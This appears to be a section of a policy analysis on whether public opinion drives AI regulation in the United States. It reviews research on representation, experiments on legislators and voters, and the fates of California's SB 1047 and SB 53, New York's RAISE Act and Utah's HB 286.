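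Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that the rich and the middle class agreed about 90 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the rich won 53 percent of the time. If they disagreed on a tenth of the 1,779 issues, the rich won about 94 times and the middle class about 84, a gap that chance could easily produce. When the rich won, the policies did not lean consistently in a conservative or liberal direction.

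Branham and colleagues' findings don't entirely refute Gilens and Page's, because the two teams measured different things. If 80 percent of the rich and 55 percent of middle-income people support a policy, Branham and colleagues count the two groups as agreeing. Gilens and Page's regression also uses the 25-point gap. Governments might be much more likely to pass policies that the rich support overwhelmingly, even when a narrow majority of everyone else also supports them.

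Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, answers part of that objection. He examined issues on which the middle and the rich differed in their levels of support, and found that policy still ended up about where it would have been if policymakers had followed the middle and ignored the rich. The two groups typically like the same policies most, even if one group's support is higher for all of them. The same outcomes are therefore consistent with a government that follows either group. Enns undermines the claim that policy ignores the middle, but he doesn't show that the middle's preferences cause policy.

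On AI, the division between the public and the companies that would have to obey the rules is probably more important than the division between income groups. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high incomes put less weight on safety, but that doesn't mean that most of them oppose regulation. If rich and middle-income majorities both want stricter rules, comparing them won't reveal much about whom legislators follow. Gilens and Page's finding about business groups is directly relevant to the conflict between companies and the public. The reply from Branham and colleagues compares income groups, so it doesn't settle whether legislators favor companies over the public.

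Business also has an advantage that these averages can hide. A company that prefers the existing rules gets what it wants whenever a bill stalls at a single veto point.

### Technical issues that few people follow

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan to explain when business wins. These rules affect who controls large companies, but few voters take an interest in them. Culpepper argues that managers usually got the rules they wanted, in large part because the public wasn't interested.

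Politicians gain little from mastering a subject that voters ignore, and reporters have little reason to cover it. Both rely on people who already understand it, many of whom work for the companies the rules would affect. Companies can use this expertise in lobbying and in the expert groups that help write the rules. Once the public pays attention, politicians can win votes by opposing the companies, and expertise alone gives the companies less influence. Culpepper contrasts takeover rules with executive pay, which can anger voters and is harder for managers to keep out of ordinary politics.

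*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) cites William Gormley's term "board room politics" for complex issues of low salience, on which citizens lose touch with the debate and officials and industry make the decisions. The statistical studies fit this account, since Page and Shapiro found a closer match between opinion and policy on salient issues, as did Lax and Phillips.

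Another possible reason for that pattern is that some of the most salient issues, such as abortion, are easy for voters to understand, and most companies have little at stake in them. Public opinion may have more influence on these issues because it faces weaker opponents, not because more people are watching. AI could help separate these explanations, because public attention to it is growing while the subject remains technical and companies' stakes remain high. If companies start to lose more often as attention grows, the complexity of the subject and the companies' stakes can't explain the change.

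If Culpepper's argument holds for AI, companies will do best on details that voters can't easily follow, such as how much computation makes a model subject to a law, what an audit covers, what counts as a reportable incident, and which state laws a federal law overrides. For example, if a popular bill required safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, raising the threshold to 10²⁷ would exempt every model between the two figures. Hardly any voters would notice the change, and the bill would keep its support in the polls.

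Politicians will probably respond to the public more on data centers than on tests for misaligned systems, because data centers are much easier to notice. Residents can see a data center, attend a hearing about it and blame it for their electricity bills. Legislators may also depend on industry for technical advice if they feel as poorly informed about AI as many of the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed.

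If Culpepper is right, the companies' position should weaken as the public pays more attention to AI. The share of people who named AI among their five priorities in Navigator's polls tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* describes the issue as a path to relevance in Washington and quotes Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, predicting that AI policy will be "a decisive issue" in the 2028 presidential election. But a lawmaker can become well known for AI without mastering details such as the definition of a reportable incident, so these may still get little public attention.

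Some evidence also counts against a strong version of the argument. Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 over a technology trade group's objections before most of the rise in Navigator's figures, so companies can lose on AI even when few voters rank it highly. One law doesn't disprove a general tendency. A better test would look at many provisions and check whether the industry got its way more often on obscure ones than on well-known ones. If it won equally often on both, salience would matter less than Culpepper thinks.

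### Who leads attention to AI

Schiff used posts on Twitter (now X) from 2017 to 2019 to test whether the public leads Congress on AI. He collected 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 articles in *The New York Times* that mentioned artificial intelligence. He found accounts for 639 of the 645 people who served in Congress during those years, but only 291 of them had tweeted about AI.

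Schiff then used lists of keywords to identify three themes. Innovation covered economic growth and new technology, ethics covered concerns such as bias, rights and safety, and competition covered rivalry with countries such as China. A message could have more than one theme.

Schiff counted public and congressional tweets about AI by week and compared them using a regression with an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model. Both counts might rise for years simply because AI was becoming a bigger subject, so the model adjusts for long-run trends. It also adjusts for the tendency of one week's count to resemble the last. It then estimates whether Congress tweeted more about AI than expected in weeks when the public did.

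The table shows Schiff's estimates of how many more congressional tweets are associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in public tweets. The *p*-value is the probability of finding an association at least that strong if none existed.

| Theme | Extra tweets from Congress per week | Average per week | Increase | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
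| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, the same percentage increase in congressional tweets was associated with only 2.4 percent more public tweets. But this test compares messages from the same week, so it can't show which increase came first.

Schiff used vector autoregression to predict weekly public, congressional and *Times* attention from the previous two weeks of data on all three. Public attention helped predict later congressional attention and accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of its variation, but congressional attention did not help predict later public attention. The newspaper's apparent influence on Congress was smaller and less certain.

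This suggests that public attention to AI came before congressional attention, at least over a few weeks. Schiff contrasts his result with a 2019 study by Barberá and colleagues, who examined 100 policy topics and found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities, though more attentive groups, including each party's supporters, played a modest role. Schiff's "public" may be closer to those groups than to the electorate, because people who post about AI are already interested in it. He notes that these users are probably younger, more educated, more urban and more often male than the population, but defends studying them by arguing that such people are also more likely to vote and contact their representatives.

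Public tweets about ethics did not significantly predict congressional tweets about ethics in either test. Schiff concludes that the public had no special role in drawing lawmakers' attention to AI's social and ethical problems. This matters for regulation because people who worry about those problems are more likely than people excited about economic growth to want strict rules.

The result is weaker evidence of no influence than it may seem, because Congress posted only 413 ethics tweets in three years, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. The estimated increase was 13 percent for ethics and 20 percent for innovation. Judging by their *p*-values, each estimate has a standard error of roughly eight or nine points, so the seven-point difference could easily be due to chance. Schiff himself does not rule out some public influence, then or later, given the size of the ethics estimate.

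His descriptive figures are stronger evidence that something other than mass public attention drove Congress's interest in ethics. Over the three years, the share of AI tweets that mentioned ethics grew from almost nothing to about half in Congress, but only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent among the public. Lawmakers may have been listening to academics and advocacy groups, who would barely show up in a count dominated by AI enthusiasts, or they may have raised the subject for their own reasons.

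Schiff warns that his methods can only "nod towards causation in a limited fashion". His models leave out elections and major events. If a company announces a new AI system on Monday, thousands of enthusiasts may post about it that day, while a senator's office may not respond until the following week. Public attention would then come first even if nobody in the office had read the posts. Schiff thinks the one-sided pattern makes this explanation less likely, but a common cause that reaches the public before Congress would produce the same pattern.

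The study also ends three years before ChatGPT came out. It has no separate theme for AI systems escaping human control, although Schiff notes that "AI safety" became more prominent in the 2020s. His results therefore can't show whether Congress now responds to fear of misaligned systems.

Schiff measured whether lawmakers mentioned AI and which themes they used, but not which rules they supported. Attention to AI does not necessarily lead to regulation. A member of Congress can post about AI without a cosponsor, a committee hearing or 60 votes in the Senate, and can respond to a worried public by posting that AI will create jobs. The public's role in getting Congress's attention may still matter, because Congress has to notice a problem before it legislates. But Congress has since paid AI far more attention without passing a comprehensive law.

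### Why opinion explains little about state AI laws

State AI laws are a better outcome to study than tweets, and there are now enough of them for statistical work, with 131 enacted in 2025 alone. A researcher could estimate support for AI regulation in each state, as Lax and Phillips did for other policies, and check whether states with more support passed more laws.

Opinion on AI probably differs too little between states for a comparison of them to show whether it affects policy. In Navigator's October poll, 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation. If each party's supporters held the same views everywhere, then, ignoring independents, support would be about 69 percent in a state where Democrats outnumber Republicans 60 to 40 and 66 percent in a state where the numbers are reversed. Even with the wider party gap in the ABC poll, the two states would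 differ by only about five points.

A difference that small can't plausibly explain why one state passes a broad AI law and another passes none. But different parties could control the two legislatures. If Democratic states passed more AI laws, the cause might be the parties' donors, ideology or allies. A researcher who used a state's party balance as a proxy for public opinion could mistake the effect of party control for responsiveness to the public.

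Politicians may also divide over AI more sharply than voters do. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff 2025) uses a case study and a survey to examine how a seemingly bipartisan issue became partisan in state legislatures. Its subtitle refers to "partisan triggers" and "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the established network of legislators, agencies and interest groups that deals with a subject, and AI can fall under several. For example, a bill on hiring software might go to people who work on business development or to people who have fought over civil rights for decades. The second group could turn the bill into a partisan dispute even if voters in both parties support it.

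If the parties divide over AI regulation, a national majority for regulation will predict less about what each state does, because the same level of support will produce different laws under different parties. Comparing states over time would help somewhat, especially if AI became much more salient in some than in others. But a new data center or a local scandal could both raise salience and change legislators' minds directly. Researchers can avoid that problem by randomizing what legislators hear, as Schiff and Schiff (2023) did with messages about AI policy in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*.

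## Experiments on lawmakers and voters

Legislators who hear often from constituents about AI differ in other ways from those who don't. Their districts may be more worried or have a new data center, and some of them may have prompted the calls by talking about AI themselves. If they then vote for stricter rules, a researcher can't tell whether the calls mattered. To find out, the researcher can toss a coin for each legislator and arrange calls only to those whose toss lands heads. This splits worried districts and talkative legislators about evenly between the two groups, along with differences nobody measured. If the legislators who got calls vote for the rules more often, either the calls caused it or more supporters ended up in that group by chance, and the researcher can calculate how likely chance is to produce a difference that large.

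Experimenters can't randomize public opinion, so they randomize something narrower, such as a poll result, a phone call or an advertisement. Legislators in both the treatment and control groups still read the news and worry about re-election, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding information or pressure to the influence voters already have. If the addition changes nothing, legislators may still be responding to voters in other ways.

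### Telling legislators what their districts think

The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson ran the best-known test of whether legislators respond when they learn what their constituents want. In 2008 New Mexico's legislature met in a special summer session to consider the governor's spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

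The experiment was small, however. New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so at most 56 received results, and all of them were voting on the same proposals. Legislators also talk to each other. If one showed her results to a colleague in the comparison group, he might change his vote too, and the difference between the groups would then understate the effect. Alexander Coppock reanalysed the data in 2014 to allow for this and put the total effect at nearly twice the original estimate. But his *Information Spillovers* (2016) reported that a coding error had made some of the 2014 results incorrect, so the doubled estimate is unreliable.

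In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) report two experiments in which they invited a total of 2,346 sitting legislators to look at accurate figures on their constituents' opinions, taken from a large 2016 survey. Only 11 percent accepted in the first experiment and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who looked at the figures were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards.

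Differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators a poll result about proposals they were about to vote on, while Kalla and Porter invited them to consult a dashboard of constituent opinion on well-known policies. A legislator who has spent years arguing about a policy probably thinks she already knows her district's view of it. Butler and Nickerson also measured how legislators voted, whereas Kalla and Porter measured how accurately they judged their constituents' opinions.

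A legislator may accept a correction without changing her position. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Adam Thal found that politicians overestimate how much their constituents are struggling financially but do not change their opinions when corrected.

Most legislators would learn little from another national poll showing majority support for AI regulation. District results on a particular provision, delivered just before a vote, would be closer to what worked in New Mexico. This approach might suit a question such as whether state AI laws should stay in force, but it probably wouldn't suit the definition of a reportable incident, because few constituents would have an opinion on it.

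### Phone calls from constituents

Legislators can learn from calls, but usually not from polls, that some voters care enough to pick up the phone. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned Michigan state legislators to receive calls from constituents who wanted them to support a particular bill. According to Bergan (2015), legislators who received at least one call were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support it.

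The abstract of the working paper, reprinted in Washington Monthly, gives the effect as about 12 percentage points, which is larger than a 12 percent increase. If half the legislators would have supported the bill anyway, a 12-point increase would bring support to 62 percent, while a 12 percent increase would bring it only to 56 percent.

Michigan has 148 state legislators. If all of them took part, half received calls, and opinion on the bill was evenly divided, chance alone would produce a gap of at least eight points between the two groups about a third of the time. Adjusting for party and other traits that predict votes can reduce that uncertainty, but the true effect could still be well above or below 12 points. Bergan also reports that the effect did not depend on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was. But each category had so few legislators that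 the study could have detected only a very large difference.

An earlier experiment by Bergan found that emails from constituents could also affect votes. Neither experiment shows that legislators were following the majority. The callers in Michigan all wanted the same thing, and a legislator who did what they asked might have been going against what most of her district wanted. A company could use the same effect by getting its employees to call. These experiments are therefore evidence that organised contact influences legislators, whether or not the organisers represent public opinion.

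### Emails about AI

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar that December. They randomly varied whether an email told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or only described the think tank. They also varied whether its theme was ethics or economic and technological competition, making six versions in all.

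One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Schiff and Schiff (2024) counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, compared with emails that only described the think tank. These are relative increases, so if 10 percent of offices had engaged with the plain description, 12.8 percent would have engaged with expert information and 13.4 percent with a story. About 2,400 offices received each kind of email, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.6 points, which is why Schiff and Schiff treat the two approaches as equally effective.

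Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five similar trials on substance use, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. The title suggests a more favourable result for stories, but the researchers had chosen legislators who had worked on substance use, whereas Schiff and Schiff wrote to all legislators, including those with no interest in AI.

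State legislators of both parties were as willing to read the emails about AI ethics as the ones about economic competition. This complicates Schiff's finding from Twitter that the public did not lead Congress on AI ethics, although the experiment covered only state legislators. The similarity between the parties may be out of date. Jacobson and colleagues describe early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan, and an office that clicked on a story about facial recognition in 2021 might now associate the subject with the other party.

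Schiff and Schiff measured attention, not votes, sponsored bills or even opinions. The person who clicked may have been an aide. Someone could also read about Williams's arrest and conclude that police need better software rather than a new law. The think tank asked for an hour of a legislator's time, which is much easier to give than a vote against a party leader or a large employer.

Engagement was highest in well-resourced legislatures, which already have staff to study technology. It was also higher in states that had not yet passed AI laws. As more states pass such laws and more groups write to lawmakers about AI, an introductory email will probably attract less interest than it did in 2021.

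Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring decisions. Working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he briefed about 75 legislators on four bills each, drawn at random from a list of 16, as he explained in an interview with the Niskanen Center. This produced about 300 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 900 without, so he could compare the same legislator's positions on bills he had and hadn't explained. The same method would suit AI bills, since a busy state legislature may consider dozens of them in a session.

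### Candidates and campaign messages

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested whether a candidate's position on AI affects how voters see them. They surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that has opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. The sample combined a national survey with larger groups in Michigan and five Republican states.

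Each respondent read about one congressional candidate, randomly labelled a Democrat or a Republican, who supported one of three randomly chosen policies: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents then said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The researchers subtracted the share who said "less likely" from the share who said "more likely".

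Both Trump and Harris voters preferred candidates who supported liability for harms to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, voters of both parties reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws through preemption. In the states where he did worst, Republican voters favoured Republican candidates who took that position. Toscano and Stone write that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials", but this last result contradicts that claim if a position can count as a winner by appealing to a candidate's own party.

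The detailed comparisons are also imprecise. Two candidate parties, three positions, three types of state and two kinds of voter make 36 groups, averaging about 170 people each. At that size, the margin of error on the difference between the "more likely" and "less likely" shares is more than ten points. The groups in Democratic states were probably smaller, because the researchers concentrated on Republican states.

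The main problem is that participants didn't choose between candidates, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. A committed Democrat can truthfully say that a Democratic candidate's support for child safety makes her more likely to vote for him, even though she was already certain to. If 40 percent of voters say "more likely" and 10 percent say "less likely", the candidate's net score is 30 points, but he may not have gained any votes. Toscano and Stone themselves advise being skeptical when people say they would switch their votes. Their experiment is good evidence of which AI positions voters like in a candidate, but not of whether those positions change votes.

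A better experiment would ask each person to choose between two candidates whose parties and positions on AI, prices and health care are assigned at random. Lundgren and Tallberg used this kind of forced choice for regulatory proposals, with no candidates or parties attached. Using it for candidates would measure AI's salience by showing how often voters give up something else they want to get the AI policy they prefer.

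Campaigns also test their messages on voters. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments run between January 2025 and March 2026 on more than 1,000 videos. The firm measured how much each video raised support for Democrats and found that videos with a populist message about AI raised it more than videos on other topics.

The example video has little to do with regulating AI systems. It warns that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, then promises replacement jobs, health care and protection from losing one's home, paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI. Viewers may have liked the guarantees and barely thought about AI. Even if viewers are randomly assigned to videos, the comparison between topics isn't randomized, because the producers choose what goes into each video. Those who made the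 AI videos may have used bolder promises or better scripts. Support measured just after a video may also fade before election day, especially once the other side has replied.

*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment in which 2,247 registered voters read how much water and electricity a large data center uses. A third of them also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or an aluminium smelter. More than 60 percent opposed a local data center, and the comparisons made little difference.

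With about 750 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference much above five points. But everyone read the raw figures, so it can't show whether mentioning water and electricity raises opposition. Each version may also have combined an alarming comparison with a reassuring one, and their effects may have cancelled out.

Politicians can change voters' minds as well as respond to them. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler worked with state legislators who sent letters to some constituents and not others. The letters took the opposite position from the one the constituent had given in a survey, and they moved opinion significantly towards the legislator's view. A legislator who votes against a popular AI bill may therefore lose less support if she explains her position, particularly on details that voters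 haven't thought about.

Experiments on voters, however well designed, cannot measure all the effects of campaign spending. According to Fortune (2026), the technology policy advocate Adam Kovacevich described super PAC spending on AI as partly a signal to other politicians. An advertisement could frighten a legislator who expects to be the next target even if it persuades no voters.

### From one vote to a national law

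The Michigan result would matter a lot in some Senate fights and very little in others. Suppose that a strict AI bill needs 60 votes to end debate and all 56 Democrats vote yes, so it needs four Republicans. Suppose also that some Republicans are persuadable, that each of them independently has a 30 percent chance of voting yes, and that calls from constituents raise that chance by 12 points.

| Persuadable Republicans | Chance of 60 votes without calls | Chance with calls |
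|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 67% |
| 5 | 3% | 10% |

The calls turn a likely defeat into a likely success if ten Republicans are persuadable, but the bill still usually fails if only five are. Real senators don't decide independently, and party leaders would press hardest on the same few people the callers were trying to reach.

The Michigan estimate of a 12-point increase is also probably too optimistic for Congress, because it comes from calls on one side of one state bill. On a national AI law, companies and their allies would organise calls too, and a Senate office that has already logged thousands of calls learns little from one more. National parties and donors have more reason to discipline a senator over a major law than a state legislator over a minor one.

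The New Mexico and Michigan experiments concerned measures that legislators were due to vote on, but many AI bills never reach a vote. An average effect across a hundred legislators is also a poor guide to whether a single committee chair or president will block a bill, since each may have made firm commitments to a party, an industry or a group of voters before the calls begin.

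## Histories of AI bills that passed, shrank or died

A few officials, including governors who could veto and a speaker who refused to schedule a vote, decided what happened to several of the best-known AI bills in the United States. Many of these bills had already won wide support from legislators and, as far as polls can show, from voters. Comparing a bill's drafts shows what was cut or weakened, but rarely why, because officials do much of their bargaining in private.

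### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. The first version would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that each lacked hazardous capabilities (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). The bill also made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken proper precautions and, according to Gizmodo's *California lawmakers once again challenge Newsom’s tech ties with AI bill*, required a "kill switch" in case a model went rogue. The testing was meant to prevent harm, while the kill switch and liability were mainly ways to respond once something had gone wrong.

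According to The American Prospect, the California Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to one, and the Assembly's first count was 41 to nine. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

Whether Governor Newsom defied the public by vetoing SB 1047 depends on which poll one believes. *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from the pro-regulation AI Policy Institute (AIPI), found 59 percent support in July, and AIPI's *Poll* found 65 percent in August. But Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce promoted just before the final votes, found only 28 percent. AIPI then wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

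| Poll of California voters, 2024 | Support SB 1047 | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, early August | 65% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt, August 9–12 | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, September 13–14 | 62% | 25% |

Rosenblatt's respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new state agency, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that some people expected companies to leave the state. The question included no argument for the bill. It also misstated who would have to comply. The American Prospect points out that the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model.

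The September poll is the best guide because its main question gave both sides' arguments and a critic helped write it. Even in that poll, support depended on what people were told. The bill's supporters led by only 48 to 33 percent when respondents learned which politicians, scientists and companies stood on each side. Rosenblatt's biased question is still informative in one respect, because an advertising campaign against a bill would sound much more like it than like AIPI's balanced summary.

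The polls also disagreed about whether California should act. Rosenblatt found that 51 percent preferred federal policy and 25 percent preferred state policy. In the September poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 percent wanted only federal regulation. The condition about Congress probably explains much of the difference, and Congress was in fact inactive.

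Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Eight of Newsom's fellow California Democrats in Congress asked him to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, publicly opposed it a day later.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that rules for large ones could give the public false confidence. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then asked a group of experts to recommend an approach, and Wiener revised his next bill, SB 53, to follow their report.

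SB 53 left out the kill switch and developers' liability for harm. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills reach the floor, cut the bill further. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

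San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* describes the remaining edits. An earlier draft required companies to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, that could create a safety risk. After September 5, 2025, the bill required a report only if the theft led to injury or death. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and fewer employees qualified for whistleblower protection. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the number of casualties that counted as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Wiener's office said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the discussions, but would not say who had asked for which edit.

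Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The law makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Companies may redact trade secrets from the published frameworks, and the law gives officials no power to inspect the redacted material.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it selected models by size, can't fully explain why he signed its successor, SB 53, which does the same. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. Expert advice doesn't fully explain his decision either. Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a response to the experts' report,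 but the law doesn't require independent audits, which were among the report's main recommendations.

Public opinion doesn't seem to have changed enough to explain the different outcomes. San Francisco Public Press cites a survey by the advocacy group TechEquity in which 70 percent of Californians supported strong AI laws, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) found large majorities for policies such as whistleblower protection. These figures are close to the better polls on SB 1047. The bill and companies' reactions to it changed the most. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Meta called the new law "a positive step", and OpenAI said it was pleased. Public support may still have helped by making it awkward for Newsom to veto AI safety bills two years in a row, but the law that passed left out most of what had made SB 1047 controversial.

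### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who later lost a primary for Congress. The bill went further than SB 53 by prohibiting large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

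*NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025) reports that just before the vote, 84 percent of 1,002 registered voters backed the bill and 8 percent opposed it, with majorities of both parties in favor. The article ran as sponsored content and omits the wording of the question, so the exact figure deserves little trust. It also reports that 64 percent would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the bill, but that question has the same weakness as Toscano and Stone's.

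Instead of vetoing a bill, New York's governor can negotiate "chapter amendments", signing the bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass another one to change it. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the RAISE Act's whole text with California's or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and the amendments on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

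The law firm Cooley compares the two versions in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| Provision | Original RAISE Act | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No prohibition; developers report on the risks |
| Maximum fine, first and repeat violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
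| Large developers | Defined by spending on computing | Defined by revenue above $500 million |
| Small models trained to imitate frontier models | Covered | Not covered |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury may be imminent |
| Casualties that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 |

The most important loss was the original law's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The amended law requires developers to describe the risk and how they handle it, but does not forbid the release. The switch from a spending test to a revenue test also matters, because an AI company can spend heavily on training while earning little. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes that the spending test would have covered more startups and Chinese developers.

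Cooley also attributes the loss of independent audits and special whistleblower protections to Hochul's amendments. MultiState instead says legislators had removed both before they passed the bill. According to MultiState, Bores's office believed existing labour law protected most whistleblowers.

Hochul gave a legal reason for her changes, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes: the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". But companies also wanted the wording she proposed. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies and startups had been urging New York to follow California's SB 53 more closely, and that her draft copied that law almost word for word. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the result because it gave companies similar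 rules in both states.

The sponsors still restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, which Hochul's draft had extended to California's 15 days. They also secured an office with broad power to write further rules, which California's law does not create. That office could strengthen the law later without another vote in the legislature, although companies can lobby it too.

Public opinion may have had more influence on whether Hochul signed the act than on what it contained. When she announced the deal, she told voters on X that she cared about protecting them from AI and the federal government didn't, which suggests that she expected them to approve of regulation. She could have said this whether or not the act included the deployment rule. Shelter had described the bill as requiring safety tests before release and safeguards against serious threats, so voters may well have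 supported the part she removed. But few voters would have compared the drafts, and the act kept its name. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict this.

### Utah, Florida and Illinois

Utah's HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), was less demanding than the original RAISE Act. It would have made developers publish safety plans, child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. A House committee supported the bill unanimously before the White House objected.

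The White House's one-sentence *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without naming any provision the administration disliked. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate, told the public radio station KUER (2026) that the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them when a reporter asked.

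The bill was dead by early March, but it is unclear whether it died in the House or the Senate. Broadband Breakfast reported that it died in the Senate, while Utah News Dispatch's *White House blocks Utah AI bill* reported that it was on hold on the House floor after the letter. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center says the letter created enough confusion to kill the bill. Her group supported the bill, so she is not neutral, but the sequence of events supports her account, since the bill cleared its committee without dissent and stalled after the letter.

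The White House could not veto a state bill, so its influence came through Republican legislators, who could suffer politically for defying a Republican president. More than 50 Republican state lawmakers responded by asking Trump to stop pressing states to abandon AI legislation. The party was divided, but a divided party can still leave a bill pending until the session ends.

Utah voters appear to have wanted some AI regulation, though support for HB 286 itself is harder to measure. The bill's sponsor claimed that 90 percent of voters supported it, in an announcement published by Utah Policy, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. Monson (2026), in *Utah & AI*, found broad support for regulating AI in many areas of life, but voters thought that parents, not the government, should be responsible for protecting children from it. They might therefore have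 welcomed public safety plans but been less sure about a state law on child protection.

Fiefia's later primary victory over a sitting senator suggests that a Republican could oppose the White House on AI without losing Republican voters. But the primary gave those voters no way to punish the White House office that wrote the letter.

Other AI bills in Utah did better than HB 286 that session. Utah News Dispatch reports that a bill on companion chatbots and bills against sexual deepfakes kept advancing. Parents and legislators can easily picture the harms these bills address. HB 286 dealt partly with catastrophes that had not happened, which may have made it easier to abandon, though the White House's opposition is a simpler explanation.

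In Florida, a single legislator blocked an AI bill. The state Senate passed an AI Bill of Rights with the backing of Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican. House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws and would not bring the bill up for a vote. Unlike in New York, the governor's support made no difference, because the bill never reached him.

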